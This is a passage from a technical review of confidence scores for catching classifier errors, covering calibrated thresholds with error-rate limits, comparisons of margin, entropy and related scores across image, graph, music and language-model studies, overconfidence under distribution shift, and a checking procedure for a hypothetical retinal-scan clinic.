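If the clinic tolerates an error rate of 15%, it can set the threshold at 0.60 and answer seven of the ten. If it tolerates only 10%, it has to raise the threshold to 0.93 and can answer only three, because of the single confident error at 0.90. The AUROC of 16/21, or 0.76, does not reflect that drop in coverage.

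One error in seven answers is also weak evidence about future scans. If the true error rate were 52%, seven answers would contain at most one error about 5% of the time, so its 95% upper limit is 52%. A clinic that wants some assurance has to set the threshold using this upper limit instead of the observed rate.

*ShiftGuard* did this for its CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 held-out images and a target error rate of 5%. The chosen threshold on top-class probability accepted 845 images, including 15 errors, an observed rate of 1.8%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2.7%. But the experiment considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and trying more combinations makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. *ShiftGuard* corrected for this, which raised the limit to 4.04%. On 10,000 new test images, the same threshold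 accepted 8,480, of which 175 were wrong, a rate of 2.06%.

Coverage falls when fewer labels are available. With a 5% target, thresholding on entropy let the system answer 85% of the test images after calibration on 1,000 images, 81% after 500 and 71% after 250. Most of this drop comes from how the upper limit is calculated. Under *ShiftGuard*'s correction, a threshold must accept at least 171 held-out images without any errors before the limit drops to 5%, or 220 with one error, so calibration on 250 images leaves almost no room for a confident mistake.

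### Margin, entropy and top-class probability compared

Mandelbaum and Weinshall cite a 1998 comparison by Zaragoza and d'Alché-Buc, which found that top-class probability and entropy were typically as good as more complex scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel made top-class probability the standard baseline for deep networks in a 2017 conference paper, and later methods for finding errors are usually compared with it.

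Kalita and Singh ran the broadest recent comparison on images. They tested 67 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds each, for a total of 201 evaluations across the four image datasets described earlier. The models included convolutional networks and transformers with frozen ImageNet features and a newly trained final layer, networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, a mixed set of 13 designs, and small ensembles. Each evaluation used 1,000 images and measured how well each score separated right predictions from wrong ones.

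They also tested a score based on their six mild image changes. It averages label stability with a measure of how little the top-class probability moves.

| AUROC for finding errors | Top-class probability | Logit margin | Entropy | Six-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | Not listed | 0.904 |
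| Mixed set of 13 designs | 0.865 | 0.870 | Not listed | 0.778 |

The first three scores perform so similarly that the choice among them hardly matters. Entropy had an AUROC 0.010 lower than top-class probability on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 higher on OCTMNIST. The dataset mattered much more. For the frozen convolutional networks, top-class probability had an AUROC of 0.950 on STL-10 and 0.778 on OCTMNIST. The score based on image changes had a lower AUROC than top-class probability in all 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, by 0.057 on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), although it takes far more computation.

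*ShiftGuard* also found little difference between top-class probability and entropy, using a single network trained from scratch. Their AUROCs were 0.9230 and 0.9233, and the interval for the difference, estimated by resampling the test images, included zero.

The energy score, which uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, is less dependable. It includes the component shared by all the logits, which cross-entropy training doesn't constrain, so scores for different images may not be comparable. On the frozen convolutional networks its AUROC was only 0.784, which Kalita and Singh attribute to the uncalibrated logit scale of the retrained final layers.

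Only *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) contradicts these results. It gives confidence scores an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 on CIFAR-10, while the other CIFAR-10 experiments put top-class probability between 0.86 and 0.93. Its own detector, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the network's hidden layers, reaches 0.79, but with a spread of 25 percentage points. The difference it found in the underlying signal was also tiny, with a Cohen's d of about 0.16, which on its own would give an AUROC of roughly 0.55 for normally distributed data. The paper therefore gives little reason to doubt the baseline.

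### When checking stability adds information

Predictions that flip when the input is rotated by two degrees tend to be less reliable, mostly because their margins were small to begin with. The margin is available from the first forward pass.

Kalita and Singh give a condition for stability to add information about correctness beyond the original output. Whether a change to the image flips the label depends on the original logits and on how far the change moves them. The original output already contains the logits, so stability can add information only through the movement. Suppose two photographs both have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. If blurring typically shifts the logits of right and wrong predictions by the same amount, blurring both photographs doesn't help tell them apart. If it typically shifts the logits of wrong predictions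 farther, those predictions will flip more often and the test is useful.

If the movement is independent of correctness once the logits are known, no score computed from the logits and the stability results can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone, which is the probability that the prediction is correct given all the logits. Top-class probability only approximates that score, so a stability test could still help in practice by making up for a poor approximation.

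Movement did not help find wrong predictions on data like the training data. Among images with similar margins, it separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of just 0.515. Kalita and Singh also fitted a model that predicts correctness from top-class probability and margin. Adding label stability to this model changed its AUROC by +0.001, and adding both label stability and the change in confidence changed it by −0.001. They found exceptions under noise corruption and deliberate attack, where the output itself is misleading.

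Among predictions with a top-class probability of at least 0.90, the ones a deployed system would accept, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for the six-change score and 0.773 for the logit margin. Confident errors are usually stable too, so repeating the prediction on slightly different images does not reveal them.

Averaging does better than checking for agreement. When Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image and used the average as the confidence score, the AUROC for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.920 to 0.939. For the mixed set of designs, it was 0.865 with or without averaging. Averaging can give a better estimate of the probabilities, while checking for agreement records only whether the label changed.

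Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, found a similar redundancy in a score for predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The score fixes each class in turn as the answer, lets the network settle, and compares the total prediction error left over for the best two classes. Although the score draws on every layer, Cacioli shows that it is approximately the logit margin plus a remainder that is mostly noise, because training never ties it to correctness. The score was worse than softmax confidence in all six experimental conditions, but the tests were small, with one random seed and 1,280 test images.

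### Graph networks and music

Results from other kinds of data are broadly similar. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (Shen, 2026) trained graph networks to predict the functions of proteins from the interactions between them. Each protein can have any of 121 functions, so the network gives a separate probability for each function. "Margin" here means the average distance of those probabilities from one half.

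Shen measured how well each score's ranking of proteins matched their ranking by loss. For six-layer networks, the rank correlation was 0.89 for entropy and −0.91 for margin, but only 0.53 for the variance across 20 passes with dropout switched on. Shen attributes the gap to dropout variance peaking for probabilities near one half, while the largest losses come from confident errors. But entropy also peaks at one half, so this can't be the whole explanation. The high correlations are easier to achieve than a high AUROC, because a calibrated network's expected loss equals its entropy, and averaging over 121 functions smooths out individual errors.

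The study mainly tested whether a protein's position in the network adds anything to these scores. Position explained a little more of the loss in 19 of 24 networks. Adding it to a model that already had entropy improved the AURC from 0.0405 to 0.0404, which is too small a difference to change which proteins someone would check.

*TCPα* tested a classifier that identifies which of 12 ragas, or melodic frameworks, a 30-second clip of Hindustani music is in.

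| Score | AUROC | Average precision in flagging errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 0.825 | 0.443 |
| Top-class probability | 0.836 | 0.506 |
| Entropy | 0.845 | 0.537 |
| Entropy after 50 dropout passes | 0.847 | 0.524 |
| Energy | 0.863 | 0.569 |

Energy is the best of these scores, although it was among the worst in Kalita and Singh's tests. The AUROCs of margin and entropy differ by only 0.02, but entropy is noticeably better at flagging errors without false alarms, which matters more than AUROC to someone with time to check only a few clips. The 50 dropout passes did no better than a single pass.

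*TCPα* trained a small extra network to predict whether the classifier is right, using the classifier's hidden features and labelled examples. The network's AUROC was 0.995. This is probably optimistic, because the tables comparing settings contain exactly the same best figures as the final comparison, which suggests that the researchers chose and tested the settings on the same data. Better evidence comes from a second task, detecting vocal ornaments, where they kept the settings unchanged. The network's AUROC there was 0.958, compared with 0.771 for top-class probability. The network therefore learned something from labelled errors that the output probabilities did not contain. On clips from another music collection, however, it was worse than top-class probability until the researchers retrained it on some of the new data.

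### Language models

A single pass also works well when a language model picks one answer from a list, a task close to ordinary classification. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. On chest X-rays, the entropy of one pass detected errors with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.856 for the average of ten passes with dropout and 0.751 for an ensemble of models. With a 5% error target, the model could answer 88.5% of the questions using the single pass and only 23.8% using the ensemble. Dropout removed 5% of a small set of added weights at a time, so the ten passes were nearly identical. Stronger dropout might have done better.

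The margin can be hard to compute when a company provides the model through an online service. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a provider that returns only the five most probable tokens at each position, which may not include every answer letter. If at least two letters are returned, the margin between the top two is exact, because any missing letter must be less probable. If only one is returned, the true margin is at least the gap between that letter and the least probable token returned. The paper recorded this gap as a lower bound in 261 of 12,672 samples. Treating the bound as the actual margin would understate the model's certainty most where the model is most certain.

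With longer answers, length itself can predict errors. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) tested how well scores identify correct answers to mathematics problems in eight combinations of model and problem set. Answer length alone had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85 on MATH500, which has harder problems, and between 0.48 and 0.63 on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems. Reports of an AUROC for entropy on long answers should therefore include the AUROC for length.

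The same paper estimated the entropy of the distribution over whole answers, using a decoding method that follows several weighted candidate answers at once. This estimate beat the log-probability of the answer in all eight settings, by 0.004 to 0.051, and the difference was statistically significant in six. On GSM8K, the average of the token entropies was slightly but not significantly better for two models.

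*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tried to improve the average by leaving out uninformative tokens, such as the later pieces of a long word, which tend to have high certainty because the first piece makes them easy to predict. It kept only the first piece of every word and number when averaging logit margin, entropy and two related measures. Depending on the measure, this improved the ranking of answers to the same question in only six to eight of 15 settings, about what one would expect if the change had no effect.

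*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the results varied across the four models tested, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

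| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

For Qwen3, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the system must either accept them all or refer them all. The probe gave these answers different scores, and the wrong ones often had higher risk scores.

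This affects the error rates a system can guarantee. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues found that thresholds on entropy could not bring Ministral's error rate below 15% unless the model answered hardly any questions. When they tuned the threshold to a strict target on held-out data, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Some overshoot is expected, because they picked the largest threshold that met the target on the held-out answers, without the allowance for chance that *ShiftGuard* used. But scores that combined entropy with the probe came much closer to the target under the same procedure, so chance can't be the main explanation. The combined score was better in most of their tests. The main exception was semantic entropy on a difficult set of medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet its targets.

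### Does the input-gradient norm help?

In Novak and colleagues' plots, the test images with the highest gradient norms were mostly misclassified, which gives some reason to hope that the input-gradient norm can help find errors. Later papers do not seem to have tested it directly against margin or entropy for this purpose, and none of the comparisons above includes it.

The closest work uses gradients with respect to the weights. Oberdiek and colleagues' weight-gradient norm only matched top-class probability. *GraN* (2020) also starts from the gradient of the loss at the predicted label, but it measures the gradient's size in each layer and trains a logistic regression on those sizes to predict errors. It first smooths the input slightly to enlarge the gradients of misclassified examples. Because the regression learns from labelled errors, *GraN*'s results don't show whether a plain norm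 is useful, and the method doesn't use the input gradient.

For two classes, the probability gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit margin. The first factor depends only on confidence, and in a linear classifier the second is the same for every input. Ranking a linear classifier's predictions by gradient norm is therefore the same as ranking them by margin, and the AUROC is identical. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) likewise reports that in a linear model the gradient of a logit cannot rank examples, while the gradient of the softmax probability can, and that the latter was useful for finding wrong labels in training data.

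In a deep network the norm of the logit-margin gradient varies between inputs, so ranking predictions by probability-gradient norm can give a different order from ranking them by margin. A prediction with p = 0.9 and a logit-margin gradient of norm 5 has a probability-gradient norm of 0.45, while one with p = 0.6 and a logit-margin gradient of norm 1 has 0.24. Ranking by probability-gradient norm therefore treats the more confident prediction as the more suspect. Whether this ranking is better than the margin's depends on whether wrong predictions have steeper logits than right ones with the same margin, which is Kalita and Singh's condition again.

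Experiments that changed images in six ways are indirect evidence that the gradient norm doesn't help find wrong predictions once the margin is known. The average squared movement of the logits under small random noise is proportional to the squared norm of the Jacobian, and faint noise was one of the six changes. Movement averaged over all six barely separated right from wrong predictions at a fixed margin. But rotation and JPEG compression aren't small random noise, so a direct test is still worth running. It would take one backward pass per image to compute the gradient of the logit margin, then an AUROC for the gradient norm within groups of images with similar margins. Until someone runs it, the gradient norm is a poor choice for deciding which predictions to refer, because the margin takes less computation and is supported by much better evidence.

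### Confident mistakes

The table gives the errors that remain in *ShiftGuard*'s test when the system answers only for the images whose predictions have the lowest entropy. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 images.

| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Share of all errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 1% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 6% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 14% |
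| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 40% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 100% |

Referring half the images removes 99% of the errors, a good result for such a simple score. But the last eight errors are among the network's most confident predictions, so catching them would require referring most of the remaining images too.

No score computed from the output can separate a wrong prediction from a right one with the same output, though a better formula can reorder predictions whose outputs differ. If a wrong and a right prediction have the same probabilities, they have the same margin and entropy, and their energies can differ only by a constant added to every logit.

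Information from the hidden layers might also help, and several groups have tried to use it. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out that a score comparing the top two classes misses inputs that clearly resemble one class more than any other but are unusual even for that class. It adds a second score that is high when the input lies where examples of the predicted class are rare. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's older score also uses distances between hidden features, and they found that it beat entropy when they adapted the training to suit it.

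*ShiftGuard* found that combining scores can make error detection worse. It measured the distance from each image's features to the average for its predicted class, which had an AUROC of 0.822 on its own. Combining that distance with top-class probability and entropy in a logistic regression lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881 and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions from 8 to 34. The paper suggests that most confident predictions have nearly identical probabilities, so even a little noise from the distance score can reorder them. This was one simple distance on one network, and a better one might do well. But a combined score needs its own test at high confidence, because adding information can make confident errors more common.

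Scores trained on labelled errors, such as the probe and the extra network for music, have more promising results, but accurate classifiers produce few errors to learn from. *ShiftGuard* fitted the combined score on 1,000 images, of which the classifier got only 76 wrong.

The remaining option is for a person to check a random sample of the accepted predictions. If 2% of the accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Checking only the predictions with small margins would miss the confident mistakes and give the clinic no estimate of how many there are.

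## Checking the measures on unfamiliar or shifted inputs

The clinic chose its threshold on held-out scans that resembled the training data. The error rate measured on those scans may no longer apply if the clinic buys a new scanner, treats a different mix of patients or receives a picture that isn't of a retina. Such differences between the training data and the data a classifier receives in use are called distribution shift. Under distribution shift, the margin, entropy and input gradient can all look reassuring while the predictions are wrong.

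### Why confidence grows far from the training data

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost every straight line leading away from the origin. Their argument has four steps:

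1. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray.
2. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of weights and a_k is a constant. Each logit is then a straight line in α with slope v_k · x.
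4. If one class has the largest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, so softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1.

The probability margin then tends to 1 and the entropy to 0. The logit gradient stays constant in the last region, but saturation shrinks the probability gradient towards 0.

Suppose a classifier has one input x, two classes and training inputs between 0 and 4. The logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 2 − x + 1.5 × max(0, x − 3).

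| x | Logit of A minus logit of B | Predicted class | Probability margin | Entropy (nats) | Probability-gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A | 0.76 | 0.365 | 0.105 |
| 3.5 | −0.75 | B | 0.36 | 0.628 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 2.5 | A | 0.85 | 0.269 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 7.5 | A | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 22.5 | A | 1.000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Between 3 and 4, the gap rises by 0.5 per unit, and it keeps rising at that rate beyond the training data. The prediction switches from B to A at x = 5, although no training input is larger than 4. By x = 10 the margin is larger than at any training input. The first-order distance doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs either. At x = 50 it is 22.5/0.5 = 45, which is the distance to the boundary at x = 5, so the prediction is very stable even though no training example supports it.

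The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows of weights in any region. If the 1.5 in the example were 1, the two classes would have the same slope beyond x = 3, the gap would stay at −1, and the probability of class B would stay at 0.73 however large x became. Hein and colleagues call their assumption very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The output would be constant throughout the outer region if, for example, every unit in the last hidden layer output zero there. Even when the rows differ, two classes can tie for the largest slope in special directions, but these make up a vanishing share of all directions.

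*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate such results about extrapolation, which concern ReLU networks. A network whose last hidden layer has bounded outputs also has bounded logits, so its confidence can't approach 1 in the limit, though it may still be very high.

With temperature scaling, confidence still becomes high, but farther from the data. Dividing the logits in the example by 10 gives x = 455 the confidence that x = 50 had before. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, every bump fades to zero, so the logits become equal and each class gets about the same probability. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from how a ReLU network computes its logits, not from softmax alone.

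### How far an input has to be

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. To see whether the effect matters at realistic distances, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled up their pixel values until a network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range. Each network still gave at least 98.7% of them a top-class probability above 95%.

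Tables of measurements often have inputs with no upper limit, such as time or income. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extended the theorem to the case where only some inputs grow. The fixed inputs add a constant in the first layer, so the network is still an ordinary ReLU network in the growing inputs. The theorem then requires the classes to have different slopes for the growing inputs.

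Hoffmann and Klein give the example of a patient with brain scans and disease scores from 2005 to 2008 who wants a prediction from a new scan in 2025. The scan may look ordinary, but its date is 17 years beyond the patient's record, and the network may put nearly all the probability on one disease stage. They found that this overconfidence already appears a few years beyond the record, and they reduce it by averaging predictions over many plausible settings of the last layer's weights.

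Even unfamiliar images that aren't extreme can receive high confidence. Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on three kinds of image that belong to none of its ten classes. The last column gives the share of each kind that would pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Images | Mean top-class probability | AUROC against CIFAR-10 images | Share accepted |
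|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.856 | 72% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 82% |

Average confidence falls on unfamiliar images, and the AUROCs are fairly high, but the threshold still accepts most of the images it should reject. The 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested gave similar AUROCs for top-class probability, 0.890 on house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-100. Their score based on six mild image changes did worse on both, at 0.841 and 0.844. A version that used only the faint noise reached 0.910 on house numbers, which they had not predicted, but it was no better than top-class probability on CIFAR-100.

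These failures can occur because a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same last-layer features as familiar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce and colleagues (2021), emphasised this cause, as *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) recounts. Extrapolation is probably not the main cause. A house number and a truck may share straight edges and flat colours, and training a network only to tell ten classes apart does not require it to keep the differences. If the features are the same, the logits and every score computed from the output are the same too.

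There is less evidence on gradients, and it concerns gradients with respect to the weights rather than the input. For the digit classifiers of Oberdiek and colleagues, the norm of the weight gradient separated correctly classified digits from greyscale photographs with an AUROC of 0.983 and from random noise with an AUROC of 0.911. Entropy did better on both, at 0.994 and 0.935. Both scores separated digits from noise less well than from photographs.

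Training can lower a classifier's confidence on some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the worst-case images close to them. For the CIFAR-10 network, test error hardly changed (8.4% instead of 8.9%), and average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263. Average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.764, so the training did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects. The theorem also still applied, since some scaling factor always raised confidence to 99.9%, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

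### Ambiguity and ignorance

A network may give two diseases a probability of 0.5 each because the scan shows signs of both, or because its training data included nothing like the scan. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training data might reduce the second but not the first. A single network's predictive entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

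An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, partly gets around this problem. Its total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions gives a measure of how much the networks disagree, also called the mutual information or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Predictions of two networks | Total entropy | Average individual entropy | Disagreement |
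|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The pairs in the top two rows have the same average prediction, so both have a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats. When both networks output (0.5, 0.5), their predictions indicate that the input is ambiguous. When each gives high probability to a different class, disagreement accounts for 0.495 of the 0.693 nats, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the bottom row, both networks give high probability to the same class, which can also happen when that class is wrong.

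In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels, which left nothing to learn that could apply to new images. All the networks learned the same random labels almost perfectly. On unseen images, each grew more confident during training while the networks disagreed more and more, and accuracy stayed near chance. Judged by its low entropy alone, any one network would have seemed reliable. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on unseen images.

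Disagreement is less dependable when the networks have learned something in common. As an input moves far along a ray, each ReLU network's entropy tends to zero, so the ensemble's entropy comes almost entirely from disagreement. If five networks each predicted one of two classes at random, all five would agree about 6% of the time. Networks trained on the same data don't make independent predictions, so they may agree much more often.

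*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also shows that similar networks can agree closely while sharing the same error, and that measuring their spread doesn't involve comparing the input with the training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles capture uncertainty from random starting weights and the random order of training examples. This was the larger part of the uncertainty in its tests, but ensembles trained on one dataset miss the uncertainty that comes from which data happened to be sampled. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) withholds automatic triage when five networks disagree. It reasonably treats the disagreement score as a proxy for ignorance, not as a clean separation of ignorance from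 other uncertainty.

Recent tests show modest gains:

- **Hospital records.** In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a five-network ensemble trained on intensive-care patients had to recognise newborns as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.752 for disagreement and 0.701 for top-class probability. This was one trained ensemble, so the result has no measure of spread.
- **Photographs.** *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found disagreement about 3.2 times as high on average for unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images as for familiar CIFAR-100 ones.
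- **Ways of measuring disagreement.** *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three on a CIFAR-10 model, and mutual information was the best at detecting unfamiliar images. It warns that the ranking can change with the kind of shift.
- **Shared features.** Kalita and Singh trained five final layers on one frozen network and averaged their predictions. On ordinary test data, the AUROC for finding errors rose only from 0.851 to 0.854. Such ensembles are less diverse than fully separate networks.

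A ratio of averages such as 3.2 is a poor guide to how well a score ranks individual inputs, because a few very high scores can raise an average without improving most comparisons between inputs. In the hospital test, the variance across the networks had the highest ratio of unfamiliar to familiar scores (2.72, compared with 2.32 for mutual information) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.750). A full ensemble multiplies the computation for training and prediction by the number of networks, so an improvement of 0.05 in AUROC may not justify using one.

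### Corrupted images

Unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, whereas corrupted inputs still belong to one but are harder to recognise because of noise, blur or bad weather. Kalita and Singh applied their comparison of scores to CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Across all kinds and strengths combined, the six-change score was again slightly worse than top-class probability at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.835.

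Noise was the exception, with the six-change score having a higher AUROC than the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four noise corruptions. The networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on these images, so the margin was a poor guide. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterward probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the six-change score had a lower AUROC than the margin by about 0.04.

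In practice, one would combine stability with confidence in a single model fitted on labelled examples. Kalita and Singh tested how much this improved error detection on noisy images when they fitted the model on different examples.

| Examples used to fit the combined model | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
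| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Every family of corruption except noise | +0.002 |

The benefit nearly disappears unless the model was fitted on noisy images. On blurred images, a model fitted on the other families of corruption made error detection worse by 0.046. The plain six-change score needs no fitting and beat the margin on noisy images, but choosing it requires knowing beforehand that noise is the problem.

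### Changed class frequencies

Some classes can become more common while the inputs in each class look the same as before. For Kalita and Singh's retinal classifiers, 47% of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. Because so few training scans showed drusen, the networks rarely predicted drusen. A ResNet-18 with only its final layer retrained recognised 12% of drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on these scans were as stable as any others.

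Across 33 training runs on this dataset, the average six-change score exceeded accuracy by 0.264, meaning that many predictions were stable but wrong. Part of this gap can be corrected by adding to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one. For drusen this is ln(0.25/0.080) = 1.14, and for normal scans it is ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64. If the normal logit was 1 higher than the drusen logit, the drusen logit is about 0.77 higher after the correction. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it never changes the predicted class.

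The correction reduced the gap from 0.264 to 0.162 and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It requires knowing the new class frequencies, and estimating them from unlabelled test scans reduced the gap only to 0.224. The correction also assumes that each class still looks the same, which might not be true with a new scanner.

Kalita and Singh confirmed the cause by reproducing the problem on CIFAR-10. They kept only 2% of the training images of birds and cats and tested on equal numbers of every class. The network recognised 9% of the birds and cats, but its predictions on them still had a label stability of 0.82. The gap grew from 0.060 to 0.175, and the correction reduced it to 0.083.

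Changed class frequencies don't fully explain the gap on the retinal scans. For networks with only the final layer retrained, the gap was still between 0.10 and 0.13 on validation scans with the same class frequencies as the training data.

### What to check before keeping a threshold

Comparing scores on old and new data doesn't require labels. Kalita and Singh used some corruptions to set an alarm that detects shifted data, then tested it on others. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on shifted and on unshifted data. This was 0.94 with top-class probability and 0.91 with the margin, but only 0.76 with label stability.

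The scores can also give a rough estimate of accuracy on new data. If a network is right on 90% of held-out examples, the threshold is the top-class probability that 90% of those examples exceed. If only 78% of the new examples exceed this threshold, the estimated accuracy is 78%. In Kalita and Singh's corruption tests, this estimate was wrong by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 points for using average confidence as the estimate.

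Those tests all used corrupted photographs. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a different kind of shift, in eight supply-chain tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models, which were boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, each gave a set of classes meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In the three worst tasks, that share fell by more than 70 percentage points, and the average entropy also fell, by between 0.75 and 1.98 nats. An alarm triggered only by rising entropy would therefore have missed the worst failures. In two of the three, the model relied mainly on a document number whose values were almost entirely new. Three standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, including one whose share fell by just 0.1 points, so a flag did not indicate how far the share had fallen.

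A sensible procedure therefore uses the scores to look for changes, and labels to measure their effect:

1. Using held-out data, save the logit margin, the entropy and the predicted class of each example. Also save the range of every input that has no natural limit.
2. Compute the same scores on a batch of new inputs. Compare low, middle and high percentiles, the share of inputs above the threshold, and the share assigned to each class. Look into changes in either direction.
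3. Refer inputs that lie well outside the saved ranges, however confident the network is about them.
4. Label a random sample of the new predictions that the threshold accepts, and count the errors.
5. Keep the threshold only if the upper limit on the error rate is within the target. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, this takes 59 labelled predictions with no errors, or 93 with one.
6. Otherwise, correct the class frequencies if they have changed, or raise the threshold, and check the result on freshly labelled examples. If margin and entropy no longer rank right predictions above wrong ones, no threshold will work, and a person should handle these inputs until someone retrains the network.

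A labelled sample is needed even when the scores look the same as before, because unfamiliar inputs that share features with familiar ones can raise the error rate while leaving the distributions of margin and entropy almost unchanged.

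## Judging whether a prediction survives small changes to the input

If compressing a retinal scan changes a classifier's answer from "normal" to "drusen", we know without a label that at least one answer is wrong. The logit margin and the input-gradient norm, computed from the original scan alone, might help predict such flips, though their accuracy depends on how the scan is altered.

### Random, natural and worst-case changes

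| Question | Direct test | What the input-gradient norm adds |
|---|---|---|
| How much does random noise move the output on average? | Run the network on noisy copies | A good estimate for faint noise |
| Does the prediction survive a natural change, such as compression or a slight rotation? | Apply the change | Little, because the norm leaves out direction |
| Could any change within a given distance flip the prediction? | Search for such a change, or prove that none exists | An estimate for very short distances |

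The gradient norm is the best of the three measures for judging the effect of noise, since its square times the noise variance approximates the expected squared change in the output. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, avoid gradients by treating the network as a black box and using its response to noisy inputs to estimate an upper limit on its mean squared error at a given noise level.

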